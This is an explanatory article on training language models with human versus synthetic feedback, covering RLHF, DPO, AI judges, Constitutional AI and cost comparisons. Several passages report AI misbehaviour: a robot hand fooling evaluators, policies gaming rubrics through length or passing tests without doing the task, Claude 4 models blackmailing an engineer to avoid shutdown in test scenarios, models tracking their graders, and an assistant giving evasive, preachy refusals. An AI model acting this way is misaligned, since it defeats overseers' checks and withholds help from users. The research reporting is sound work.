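# Learning from human and synthetic feedback when human feedback is scarce

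## Kinds of feedback and why human feedback runs short

Machine learning works best when a designer can state the goal as a number to raise or lower. But nobody has written a formula for much of what people want from AI systems, such as a faithful summary or a tactful reply. Developers instead ask people to judge samples of a system's behaviour, then train the system to produce more of what they approved of. The best-known version of this is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), researchers first used RLHF on control problems, and it became widely known with the release of ChatGPT.

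Collecting human judgements takes time and money, and some are hard to get however much a developer pays. Developers therefore also use synthetic feedback, which comes from a model or a program and is cheap and quick to produce. It is still unclear when synthetic feedback is good enough to replace human judgements, and where a project should use the few human judgements it can afford.

### One summary, four kinds of feedback

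Suppose a hospital wants a language model to summarize discharge reports for family doctors. One report is about a 72-year-old woman with pneumonia. A chest scan also showed a 9-millimetre nodule in her right lung, and the radiologist asked for another scan in three months. The model writes two summaries of the report.

Summary A: "Pneumonia; recovered on antibiotics. Went home in good condition."

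Summary B: "Pneumonia; recovered on antibiotics. Scan showed a 9 mm nodule in the right lung. Repeat scan in six months."

A doctor could respond to summary B in any of these ways:

| Kind of feedback | What the doctor records |
|---|---|
| Preference label | B is better than A |
| Correction | Change "six months" to "three months" |
| Acceptance | B is acceptable |
| Rejection | B is unacceptable |

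B is better than A, which leaves out the nodule, but B still contains an error that could delay a cancer diagnosis. As Lambert notes, the answer chosen in a preference label need not be correct, only better than the alternative. The doctor who accepted B probably skimmed past the interval. The rejection is right but doesn't identify the two wrong words.

The correction carries the most information, and it also implies a preference label, since the corrected text is preferred to the original. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) defines a correction as a change Δ to a stretch of behaviour ξ such that ξ + Δ is preferable to ξ. *Bridging the Gap* (Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues, 2023), a survey of feedback on generated text, treats all forms of feedback as functions that take an input and one or more outputs and return a value, which may be a yes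 or no, a score, a ranking, an edit or a written comment.

Richer feedback takes more work to give. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, observe that corrections require relatively high effort and depend on the evaluator's skill. Comparisons are easier but don't record how strong a preference is. In their example, one type of action is always worth 1 to the evaluator. Another is worth 10, but the evaluator notices its value only 40% of the time and otherwise counts it as 0. The first type wins 60% of the comparisons, even though the evaluator values the second at 4 on average.

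### How labels change a model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible summary of a report. The policy is the model being trained, viewed as this probability distribution. Training usually starts from a model that already writes passable summaries, and developers keep a frozen copy of it, called the reference policy, for comparison.

People can label only a small share of what the policy might write. To score the rest, developers train a reward model, which takes an output and returns a number r. The usual link between those numbers and people's choices is the Bradley-Terry model:

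P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. If the reward model gives summary B a score of 1.5 and summary A a score of 0.5, the difference is 1 and the predicted chance that a doctor prefers B is about 73%. A difference of 3 gives about 95%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten to every score leaves the predictions unchanged. Training adjusts the scores to minimise −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the labelled pairs. In the example with a difference of 1, the loss is 0.31 if the doctor chose B and 1.31 if the doctor chose A.

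The policy then writes new summaries, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring ones more probable. Without a restraint this tends to go wrong, because the reward model is reliable only for outputs like those in its training data. Casper and colleagues report that language models trained this way often drift into nonsense that happens to score well. Developers therefore subtract a KL penalty (after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another) and maximise

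average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is the report, y a summary, π the policy and π_ref the reference policy. The KL term is the average, over the policy's own outputs, of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x). It is zero when the two policies agree. If the policy is 20 times as likely as the reference to write a given summary, the log ratio is about 3, and with β = 0.1 that summary's score drops by 0.3.

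Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. The policy that maximises the objective above has a known form: it is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Turned round, this gives the reward as β · log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on x. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same x, so the extra term cancels. The result is the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO), in which w is the preferred output and l the other:

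loss = −log σ( β · log[π(w|x)/π_ref(w|x)] − β · log[π(l|x)/π_ref(l|x)] )

At the start of training, the policy equals its reference, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of summary B and halves that of A, the loss with β = 0.1 falls to about 0.63. Each step raises the probability of the preferred output and lowers that of the other, and the step is larger for pairs that the policy still ranks in the wrong order. DPO needs both outputs in a pair, so learning from a lone rejection requires a different objective.

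### Why people's judgements run short

The most obvious constraint is price. Lambert estimates that one human preference label costs about a dollar or more, sometimes over ten, while one from a model costs less than a cent. Anyone with enough money can remove this shortage. Casper and colleagues still count the trade-off between cost and quality as a fundamental problem of RLHF rather than a tractable one, because every budget is finite. By fundamental, they mean that no improvement within RLHF would fully solve it.

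Spending more only partly reduces the delay in getting human feedback. In the contracts Lambert describes, a vendor delivers labels in weekly batches over about six weeks, and the buyer hopes to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week. Labels are most useful when they are on-policy, meaning that annotators judged outputs from the current version of the model. The model changes while the buyer waits, so a late batch may cover mistakes the model no longer makes. Hiring more annotators shortens the wait, but someone still has to write the instructions, check the early batches and throw out the bad ones.

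Expert feedback takes even longer to buy. According to Lambert, customers who want labels on mathematics or code must book them weeks ahead. Higher pay draws specialists from other work, but training new ones, such as radiologists, takes years. A hospital that has its own doctors grade summaries takes them away from patients.

Some feedback is also dangerous to collect. A doctor comparing two summaries on a screen puts no one at risk, but a car that is learning to merge shows some of its worst faults only in traffic. The person supervising it must either let a mistake happen or step in early, and if they step in, nobody learns what would have happened. Money can buy simulators, closed tracks and safety drivers, which make many errors easier to observe, but it can't make real accidents an acceptable source of labels.

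Some outputs are too difficult for the people judging them to evaluate reliably. Casper and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which reviewers of model-written summaries missed over half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. They also cite a robotic hand that learned to move into the evaluators' line of sight to an object instead of towards the object, because the evaluators saw only a flat image and could not tell the difference. Buying a second camera would probably have exposed the robot's error. Paying for more time would not have helped the summary reviewers, but paying for better-qualified reviewers might have. A larger budget can therefore still help at this level of difficulty, but it stops helping once nobody available understands the output better than the model does.

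Finally, people can often see that something is wrong without knowing what would be right. A nurse may recognise an impossible dose in a summary without knowing the correct one, and a referee may find a gap in a proof without being able to fill it. Lambert says it is far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Someone can be paid to find the correct dose by asking a pharmacist or checking the original prescription. But there may be nobody who can be paid to fix the proof, in which case the only honest feedback is to reject it.

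### Three tests of a substitute

A developer can use a judge, a language model prompted or trained to evaluate outputs, to do the labelling instead of people. Whether the judge is an adequate substitute depends on how it is tested. The test could be how closely its labels agree with people's, how good a model trained on its labels is, or how that model compares with one trained on human labels when the same budget is spent on each set of labels.

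Agreement is the quickest to measure. The developer runs the judge on pairs that people have already labelled and counts the matches. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) reports this check for two annotators, both co-authors, with 50 comparisons for each of two tasks. On helpfulness, the annotators agreed with each other 80% of the time, and the judge agreed with them 72% and 76% of the time. On summarisation, the annotators agreed on only 60% of comparisons, while the judge matched one of them on 78% and the other on 66%. With 50 comparisons, the sampling error is around 13 points either way, which is too large to conclude that the judge predicts a person's preferences on summaries better than another person would. The judge in this check also scored the finished models, but a different one had labelled the training data.

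The 60% agreement rate also shows that human judgments are an unreliable standard. Suppose one summary in each pair really is better, and two equally accurate annotators make independent errors. If they agree 60% of the time, each is right about 72% of the time, so a perfect judge would agree with either of them only about 72% of the time. Casper and colleagues report agreement rates of 63% to 77% from several well-known RLHF projects, so the problem is not limited to small samples.

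Averaging several people's ratings gives a steadier target, but it can make an automated judge look too good in comparison with people. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) re-examined three software engineering benchmarks and found that raters diverged on more than a third of the items for every criterion. In one benchmark, six volunteers rated notes describing code changes on a scale from 0 to 4, and their ratings differed by two points or more on nearly half the notes. Earlier studies had compared the judge with the median rating but compared people with one another, which favored the judge because a median is steadier than one person's rating. He, Shan and colleagues instead scored each person against the median of the others, and the best judge from every original study then fell below the human baseline overall.

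Not all disagreement is error. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) reviews evidence that it can come from ambiguous wording or differing values, in which case no single right label exists for a judge to match. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) adds that some annotators answer without holding any opinion. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent annotators from their data, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. A judge's agreement score therefore depends partly on whose labels the developer keeps.

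Feedback that agrees closely with good labels can still produce a poor model after training. Agreement scores count every mismatch equally, but in training, scattered mistakes partly cancel out, while the policy can learn mistakes that consistently lean one way. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are high-noise and low-bias, while synthetic labels are low-noise and high-bias.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang et al., 2025) proves that even a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy slowly. For example, a reward model could rank every pair of summaries correctly but use most of its range on gibberish the policy never writes, and give nearly equal scores to the summaries it does write. Training would be very slow, because the size of each update depends on how widely the scores of likely outputs are spread. The paper's lower bound on training time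 grows as the variance of those scores to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises the bound tenfold. The proof that a perfectly accurate reward model can do worse than a far less accurate one covers a simplified kind of policy, but the paper's experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, found something similar with judges on medical and scientific questions. They had a judge mark each criterion either true or false or on a scale from 0 to 10. With the stronger of their two judges, the 0-to-10 marks agreed less with the reference labels in all four settings, but the policies trained on them scored higher in seven of eight comparisons. Finer marks produce fewer ties, and a policy learns nothing from a question when all its answers receive the same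 reward. Most of the gains were small, and stronger models, not people, supplied both the reference labels and the final grades.

The match between the reward model and the policy it trains also matters. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark that scores reward models on accuracy, includes training runs as well. In those runs, reward models with scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of about the same quality, but quality dropped significantly when the reward model and the policy came from different base models.

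Both of these tests leave out price. Banerjee and colleagues compare human and synthetic labels at equal cost instead of in equal numbers. They estimate that one human helpfulness label costs as much as about 130 synthetic ones, so a budget for 100 human labels buys about 13,000 synthetic labels. A win at equal cost does not show that a judge's labels are as good as a person's, because worse labels can win through volume alone. Conversely, a judge that needs a large model and many repeated votes could match people label for label but lose at equal cost. The source that wins at $400 may also not win at $13,000, because the policy tends to learn less from each additional label from the same judge.

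## How language models produce preference labels

A judge writes text, but a reward model learns from numbers. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback), Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) describe a way to turn the text into numbers. They had a large general-purpose language model from Google label pairs of outputs, trained a reward model on the labels, and used the reward model to train a much smaller language model. One of their tasks was summarising Reddit posts, and the two discharge summaries of the pneumonia case could go through the same steps.

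### From prompt to policy

The judge's prompt begins with a description of the task, optionally followed by a few worked examples. It then gives the hospital report and both summaries, with A as summary 1 and B as summary 2. It ends with "Preferred Summary=", so that the most likely continuation is 1 or 2. Lee and colleagues tried two task descriptions. In the short one, they only asked which summary is better. In the detailed one, they defined coherence, accuracy and coverage, much as instructions for human annotators do.

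The developer can also first ask the judge to explain which summary is better, by putting that request at the end of the prompt. The developer then adds the judge's short rationale to the prompt, followed by the original ending, and runs the model again. The rationale may be wrong. In one of the paper's examples, the judge faulted a summary for stating that the writer's girlfriend had graduated from college, although the summary mentions her "lack of college graduation".

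A language model gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The developer looks up the probabilities of "1" and "2" and ignores the rest. Suppose they are 20% and 60%. Rescaling them to add up to one, which is what the softmax function does with their logarithms, gives

P(B is better) = 0.60 / (0.20 + 0.60) = 0.75

Many judges favour whichever summary comes first, or whichever comes second, so the developer repeats the comparison with the order reversed. If B now gets 95%, averaging the two results gives a soft label of 85% for B and 15% for A. A hard label would record only that B won. The largest judge in the study picked the same position in both orders for 18% of pairs, and the smallest for 56%. Averaging cancels this bias, but if a judge gives 80% to whichever summary comes first, the label is 50-50 and doesn't show which summary is better.

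The reward model then learns from the soft label by minimising

loss = −0.85 · log σ(d) − 0.15 · log σ(−d), where d = r(B) − r(A)

The loss is lowest when σ(d) = 0.85, where d, the difference in scores, is about 1.7. With a hard label the loss would keep falling as d grew, however close the two summaries were.

From here on, training no longer uses the judge and works as it does with human labels. In the study, people liked the resulting summaries about as much as those from a policy trained on human labels.

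### Scoring outputs during training

The reward model learns from outputs that the policy wrote before its training began, so its scores become less reliable as the policy changes. Lee and colleagues therefore also tried a variant without a reward model, which they call direct RLAIF. The judge receives each new summary as the policy writes it, with an instruction to rate it from 1 (awful) to 10 (perfect). The developer takes the probabilities of the ten possible scores, rescales them to add up to one and computes the average:

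s(y|x) = Σ i · P(i | y, x), for i from 1 to 10

If the judge assigns a probability of 10% to a score of 6, 50% to 7 and 40% to 8, the average score is 7.3. Lee and colleagues convert this average to a scale from −1 to 1, which would give a reward of 0.4 if the conversion is linear. Two summaries whose most likely score is 7 can still receive different rewards, so ties are rare.

This variant needs no preference labels, but the judge must run on every output throughout training instead of labelling each pair once. To save computation, Lee and colleagues used their smallest model as the judge. In the dialogue task, the judge was the same model as the policy before training, and people still preferred the trained policy's answers to the original's in 66% of comparisons.

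Direct scoring, in which a judge scores one output at a time without comparing it with another, solves the problem of the outdated reward model but may give noisier feedback. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which pairwise judgements were often less noisy than single scores and closer to human preferences.

### Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had trained a policy on a model's preferences two years earlier, in *Constitutional AI* (2022). They wanted an assistant that would refuse harmful requests and explain why. Their previous assistant, trained on human labels, often gave stock replies such as "I can't answer that" because crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers. Changing what the labels rewarded would have meant paying for new ones. When a model labels outputs using written principles, the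 developer can edit the principles and run the labelling again.

The method has two stages. In the first, the researchers gave a model trained only to be helpful a request meant to draw out a harmful answer. In the paper's example, a user wanted to get into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommended an app. The researchers then prompted the model to list what was harmful about its answer, and prompted it again to rewrite the answer accordingly. The rewritten answer advised the user not to do it. They repeated the critique and rewrite four times for each request, drawing one of 16 principles at random each time, and trained a new model on the rewritten answers. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the rewritten answers were generally less harmful.

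In the second stage, the new model generates two answers to each request. A separate model receives both answers and a randomly chosen principle, such as to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. The probabilities it assigns to the two options become a soft label, as in Lee and colleagues' later procedure.

When the judge reasoned before choosing, its rationale usually named a winner, so the probabilities that followed were close to 0 or 1. Clamping these labels to between 40% and 60% gave better results. The loss above is lowest at a score difference of 4.6 for a label of 99%, but at only 0.4 for a label of 60%. With unclamped labels, the policy learned to give more extreme answers.

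Constitutional AI replaced only some of the human labels. The reward model learned from 182,831 harmlessness comparisons labelled by a model and 135,296 helpfulness comparisons labelled by people, so people still supplied about 43% of the labels. People also wrote the worked examples in the prompts and 42,496 of the harmful requests, and crowdworkers compared the finished models. Bai and colleagues wrote the 16 principles. They call the selection ad hoc and recommend that a larger set of stakeholders redevelop the principles for real use.

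### Verifiers and rubrics

A general principle leaves much of the decision to the judge. Developers can leave less to the judge by giving it a rubric (a list of specific criteria), or they can replace the judge with a verifier.

| Source of feedback | What people supply | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Judge with principles | A few general principles | The judge fills the gaps with leanings of its own |
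| Verifier with reference answers | Problems with known answers | Faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer |
| Verifier with tests | Tests that a program must pass | Code that passes the tests but doesn't do the job |
| Judge with a rubric | Specific criteria, often with points | Qualities missing from the list, and padding that meets more of it |

Verifiers can produce preference labels without anyone comparing outputs. Singh and colleagues collected several answers to each problem in a large set of olympiad-style maths problems, marked each answer right or wrong against the known solution, and paired right answers with wrong ones from the same model. A developer can also use the pass or fail result directly as the reward, without forming pairs. For the discharge summaries, a program could check for "9 mm" and "three months". It would fail summary B, which none of the preference labels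 did. But it would also fail a correct summary that used "in 12 weeks" instead, and it wouldn't measure readability.

Checking only the final answer also gives full reward to a solution that reaches the right answer through wrong steps, as *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes. People can label every step, but that is expensive. A cheaper method is to restart the model many times from each step and count how often it reaches the known answer. If six of eight attempts succeed from step three but only one of eight from step four, step four is probably wrong. The estimate depends on the model, since a capable one may recover from a bad step and a weak one may fail after a good one. The survey cites a study in which this method was worse than a judge at finding the faulty steps. It also reports, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek, that in large-scale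 reinforcement learning the extra computation for step-by-step rewards outweighed the benefits.

Rubrics suit tasks with several requirements and no single right answer. Suppose the doctors award two points for the main diagnosis, three for the nodule and its size, four for the correct date of the repeat scan and one for the patient's condition on leaving. The judge checks each item separately. Summary A gets three points out of ten and summary B gets five, so B still wins, but the breakdown shows that B has the date wrong. Correcting the date would raise its score to nine.

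The length problem also appears in testing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on one of the company's models, reports results on HealthBench, a set of health questions for which graders mark the answers against rubrics. Longer answers have more chances to meet a criterion, so OpenAI deducts points for length beyond 2,000 characters. On the version for clinicians, the older model GPT-5.5 averaged 3,818 characters per answer, and the deduction lowered its score from 57.2 to 51.8. If a developer used such a rubric as a training reward without a similar correction, the policy could raise its reward just by writing more.

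### What laboratories use now

Anthropic still trains its models with a constitution, but it has replaced its list of standalone principles with a long explanation of the behaviour it wants and why (*Claude's new constitution*, 2026). Claude uses the document to write training conversations and answers, and to rank possible responses. A ranking gives a preference label for each pair of responses, so ranking four responses produces six labels.

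Judges also decide which examples enter the training data. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to correct a fault in Claude 4 models, which sometimes did things like blackmail an engineer to avoid a shutdown in fictional test scenarios. They generated similar scenarios and had a judge keep only the transcripts in which the assistant behaved properly. Training on about 10,000 of these lowered the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Filtering with the reward model from RLHF worked even less well, probably because that model was poorly calibrated for such situations. When the researchers prompted for answers that also discussed the ethical reasons for the decision, the rate fell to about 3%. The judge had apparently applied its criterion correctly, but the criterion didn't cover the ethical reasoning, which mattered most.

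Anthropic still uses human labels. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic states that it engages crowdworkers for preference selection (choosing between outputs), safety evaluation and adversarial testing. This does not establish how much of the training depends on the crowdworkers' choices.

OpenAI also combines several sources. According to the GPT-5.6 system card, its training data includes material that users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate. OpenAI trains its reasoning models with reinforcement learning, in which they try different strategies and learn to recognise their mistakes. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI changed how it grades outputs during this stage, and it penalises cheating and unauthorised actions. It also uses a large set of worked examples to teach the model its Model Spec, a document of behavioural principles comparable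 to Anthropic's constitution.

Both companies also watch for signs that a model is responding to the grading itself. OpenAI searches the model's written reasoning for passages about how a grader will score it. Anthropic found that Mythos 5's awareness of the grader in coding exercises increased during training. A policy that can predict what a judge or verifier checks may learn to satisfy the check without doing the task properly.

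### What people do when a judge does the labelling

Lee and colleagues replaced the human labels in their training data, but they still needed human labels to choose the judge's prompt. For each task, they compared up to eleven prompts on 3,000 to 4,000 pairs that people had already labelled. For summaries, detailed instructions with reasoning worked best, and the judge agreed with people on 78.0% of pairs. Agreement fell to 69.8% with eight worked examples in the prompt. For harmlessness, the best prompt had short instructions and two worked examples.

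Lee and colleagues tested their judge only on summary pairs where the annotators had been highly confident, and those are probably easier. So although its 78.0% agreement is slightly higher than the 73% to 77% that an earlier study estimated for people on the same dataset, it doesn't show that the judge matches a person on close calls. The figure is still useful for choosing between prompts.

People also have to check how the policy behaves after training. Bai and colleagues found that too much training made their assistant preachy. It scolded users, or told them "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in reply to most harmful requests. The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, and the answers seemed to improve. None of the 16 principles had called for this behaviour, so rereading them would probably not have revealed the problem.

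A judge that passes its first check can still become outdated. Singh and colleagues trained nine judges on maths answers from older, weaker models and tested them on answers from newer, stronger ones. All nine were less accurate on the newer answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Some of the drop may reflect harder comparisons, since a strong model's mistakes are likely to be less obvious. But judges trained on the newer answers did better in every case, by 0.3 to 7.6 points, so the age of the training data was part of the cause. The judges were also less accurate on questions that were not in their training data. A developer whose policy keeps improving, or moves on to new kinds of task, therefore needs fresh trusted labels to recheck the judge.

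Lee and colleagues advise extreme caution with AI feedback in medicine, law and employment, where they still regard trained human experts as the gold standard. A hospital that used an AI judge anyway would need its doctors to write the rubric, label enough pairs to test the judge and read samples of the policy's summaries during training. The doctors would make far fewer decisions than if they labelled every pair, but each could affect many more labels. For example, if they left intervals out of the rubric, the judge could miss a wrong interval in every summary it scored, rather than in the single pair a doctor might mislabel.

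## Human and synthetic preferences compared at equal size and equal cost

A comparison of human and synthetic labels can hold constant either the number of labels or the money spent on them. Early studies held the number constant. Lee and colleagues also kept the outputs the same by having their judge relabel the pairs in existing sets of human comparisons, about 92,000 for summaries of Reddit posts and over 40,000 for each of two dialogue tasks. They trained one policy on the human labels and another on the judge's, so any difference between the policies should come almost entirely from the labels.

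People then evaluated the policies' outputs. The baseline was the same model before it had learned from any preferences.

| Human evaluators' verdict | Policy trained on human labels | Policy trained on synthetic labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the baseline's | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful answers preferred to the baseline's | 64% | 63% |
| Answers rated harmless (baseline: 64%) | 76% | 88% |

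The gaps of one and two points are within statistical noise, and when evaluators compared the two policies directly, each won about half the time. The policy trained on synthetic labels clearly did better on harmlessness. But a policy can get a perfect harmless rate by refusing every request, so the 88% rate doesn't show that this policy's answers were more useful.

Length explains part of the improvement over the baseline. Summaries averaged 161 characters from the policy trained on human labels, 164 from the one trained on synthetic labels, and 132 from the baseline, and people may prefer longer summaries. Lee and colleagues estimated that at equal length, the win rates against the baseline would be 61% for human labels and 59% for synthetic ones. This adjustment removes more than half of each policy's advantage over the baseline, but the two policies still perform about equally well.

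The reward model trained on human labels correctly predicted 79.3% of held-out human preferences between summaries, and the one trained on synthetic labels predicted 74.2%. For helpful dialogue, the gap was eight points. People who read the policies' outputs could not tell the difference, but a developer who checked only the reward models would have concluded that the synthetic labels were worse.

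### A stronger judge or a better teacher

How much a policy gains from feedback also depends on how good it was beforehand. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* that this had made feedback from models look better than it was. In many projects, the policy first learned to imitate answers from a teacher model, often GPT-3.5, and then learned from the preferences of a judge, often GPT-4. The second stage therefore introduced both a stronger model and a different kind of training, and either could have caused the improvement.

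Sharma and colleagues separated the two by having the strong model supply both the answers and the preferences. They trained several open models on a fixed set of user requests. In the usual arrangement, a model imitated GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the requests and learned from GPT-4's preferences on the other 90%. This typically raised its win rate by more than ten points over imitating GPT-3.5 on all the requests. But a model that only imitated GPT-4's answers did as well or better. When GPT-4 supplied both the answers and the preferences, the preferences added little or nothing. They found the same pattern with Anthropic's Claude in place of GPT-4.

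The test favoured the preference labels, because the model that supplied them also scored the finished policies, using the same prompt. This makes the result for imitation more convincing, but no person checked whether the policies had improved.

The paper offers an explanation using a toy problem with 100 possible answers, ranked by quality. The teacher's answers cluster around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. A student that copies the teacher ends up near the 80th. A student that learns from labels on pairs of its own answers improves, but stays well below the teacher because its pairs contain hardly any excellent answers to reinforce. Preference labels would be more useful if the student sometimes produced better answers than the teacher.

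This doesn't undermine the equality that Lee and colleagues found, since both of their policies started from the same baseline. But some of the synthetic policy's gain may have come from having a judge much larger than itself. When Lee and colleagues used a judge of the same size as the policy, people preferred the resulting summaries to the baseline's in 68% of comparisons, compared with 71% for the large judge. So on that task, the policy could improve without a larger judge.

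A developer with access to a strong model, though, may do better to ask it for answers than for labels. Answers may also be cheaper, since the model has to read two answers to compare them. Sharma and colleagues warn against extending this advice to people, who find it easier to compare answers than to write them.

### What a label costs

Lee and colleagues estimated that a human label on a pair of summaries would cost $0.67, based on Google's 2023 rate of about 11 cents per 50 words and an average of 304 words to read. They estimated $0.06 for a label from GPT-4, which would read each pair in both orders. At those prices, the 92,000 labels for their summarisation task would cost about $62,000 from people and $5,500 from GPT-4.

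In *HRLAIF* (2024), having three annotators label a pair cost ¥6.3 in total, while having GPT-3.5 rank nine answers to one prompt cost ¥0.32. Nine answers make 36 pairs, so a synthetic label for one pair cost less than ¥0.01.

Banerjee and colleagues put the cost of a human example at $1.30, near the bottom of Lambert's range. They derived this figure from *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), for which Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues spent at least $60,000 on crowdworkers to collect about 39,000 conversations. The published dataset has roughly 45,000 examples, so the cost per example is between about $1.30 and $1.55.

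That money paid crowdworkers to try to provoke an assistant into harmful behaviour. They wrote their own messages and, at every turn, chose the more harmful of two replies. So $1.30 is roughly the price of a short conversation containing one or more comparisons, and someone who only had to compare two summaries might charge less. On the other hand, Ganguli and colleagues estimate that engineering time and computing raised their total cost at least tenfold. Banerjee and colleagues count only the annotators' pay on the human side and only the computing on the synthetic side.

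| Estimate | Human label or example | Synthetic label or example | Human price divided by synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | $0.67 | $0.06 | 11 |
| Banerjee and colleagues, summarisation | $1.30 | $0.0194 | 67 |
| Banerjee and colleagues, helpfulness | $1.30 | $0.0102 | 127 |
| *HRLAIF* | ¥6.3 | ¥0.009 | about 700 |

The ratio depends heavily on the developer's choices, such as how many annotators see each pair and which model is the judge. In the study by Banerjee and colleagues, the judge voted 32 times on every pair. Writing the conversations and answers for the whole helpfulness dataset cost about $16, and judging them cost $1,053. With a single vote per pair, each example would have cost about a twentieth as much. The extra votes may have added little, since on average about nine in ten votes agreed with the majority.

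### What $400 buys

For their equal-cost comparison, Banerjee and colleagues trained three open models (Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B) on two tasks, holding helpful conversations and summarizing Reddit posts. The human data came from existing datasets. For the synthetic data, an 8-billion-parameter model wrote the conversations, the posts and two candidate outputs for each, and a 32-billion-parameter model chose between the outputs.

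Training was the same for both kinds of data. The model first learned to imitate the preferred outputs, then learned from the pairs with DPO. To measure the win rate, a third model compared the trained model's outputs with reference outputs on 2,048 test prompts.

With $400, a developer can buy about 307 human examples at $1.30 each, about 39,200 synthetic examples for helpfulness at $0.0102 each, or about 20,600 synthetic examples for summarisation at $0.0194 each.

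| Budget | Human examples | Synthetic, helpfulness | Synthetic, summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | 9,800 | 5,200 |
| $400 | 307 | 39,200 | 20,600 |
| $1,000 | 769 | 98,000 | 51,500 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | not tested | not tested |

On helpfulness, the models trained on synthetic data made most of their gains within the first few hundred dollars of spending. After that, Llama and Qwen levelled off, but Olmo's win rate fell from 87.6% to 79.4% at $1,000, while the share of its answers that stopped mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. The researchers suspect that the quality of the synthetic data limited the gains, since one small model wrote all of it and one judge labelled it.

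The human data showed the opposite pattern. Up to $1,000, models trained on HelpSteer3, the best of the three human datasets for helpfulness, performed about as well as before training. At $13,000 they had caught up with the models trained on synthetic data, and Llama and Qwen, but not Olmo, passed the highest win rate they had reached with synthetic data. No budget between $1,000 and $13,000 was tested on this task, so the point where human data overtook synthetic data for Llama and Qwen could lie anywhere between 769 and 10,000 human examples.

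On summarisation, human data never matched synthetic data. Most of the improvement from synthetic data came within the first $100. Olmo and Llama, which could hardly summarise before training, barely improved with up to $1,000 of human data and then rose sharply at $13,000. Even with that much human data, Llama reached only 59%, compared with a best of 72% with synthetic data.

Qwen could already summarise moderately well, and a small amount of human data made it worse. Its win rate started at 41%, fell to 20% with 230 human examples and was 31% with 3,000. It returned to its starting level at about 6,000 examples, or $7,800, and reached 53% with 12,000. The researchers suggest that a small dataset can damage an ability the model already has before there is enough data to improve it. This is probably the study's most worrying result for someone with a competent model and a few hundred human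 labels, because using that few labels gave worse summaries than using none.

### Why mixing the two did not help

A developer might hope to combine the low price of synthetic data with the higher ceiling of human data. Banerjee and colleagues tried this with a budget of $13,000, spending between 95% and 99% of it on human examples. The shares have to be this lopsided because of the prices. If a fraction α of the budget goes to people, the number of synthetic examples per human one is

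(1 − α) / α × (human price / synthetic price)

For helpfulness, a human example costs about 130 times as much as a synthetic one, so spending 90% of the budget on human examples and 10% on synthetic ones still buys 14 synthetic examples for every human one. A 99/1 split buys 1.3 synthetic examples for every human one.

Almost every mixture did worse than the better of the two sources used alone, and several did worse than both. On summarisation, Llama's win rate was between 52% and 56% with mixed data, compared with 59% with human data and 72% with synthetic data.

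This is probably because the human and synthetic examples contain different styles of summary. The mixed summarisation model wrote the shortest outputs, averaging 37 tokens, compared with 92 for models trained on synthetic summaries and 213 for those trained on human data. A shortage of data can't explain the result, because training on either part of the mix alone would have worked better. At a 95/5 split, Llama's training set held 9,500 human examples, nearly as many as $13,000 buys, and about 33,500 synthetic ones, more than $400 buys.

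Lee and colleagues also trained a reward model on human and synthetic labels together. People preferred the resulting summaries to the baseline summaries 71% of the time, compared with 74% for human labels alone in the same experiment. The difference was not significant. Neither experiment tested choosing which examples people should label, which may be a better use of a small human budget than spending a fixed share of the money on human labels.

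### Human datasets differ from one another

Some of the human data in these comparisons is not very good. For helpfulness, Banerjee and colleagues also tested the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), which contains pairs of Reddit comments. SHP counts a comment as preferred if it scored higher than an earlier comment on the same post; nobody was asked which was more helpful. Models trained on SHP did worse than the untrained baseline in all three model families.

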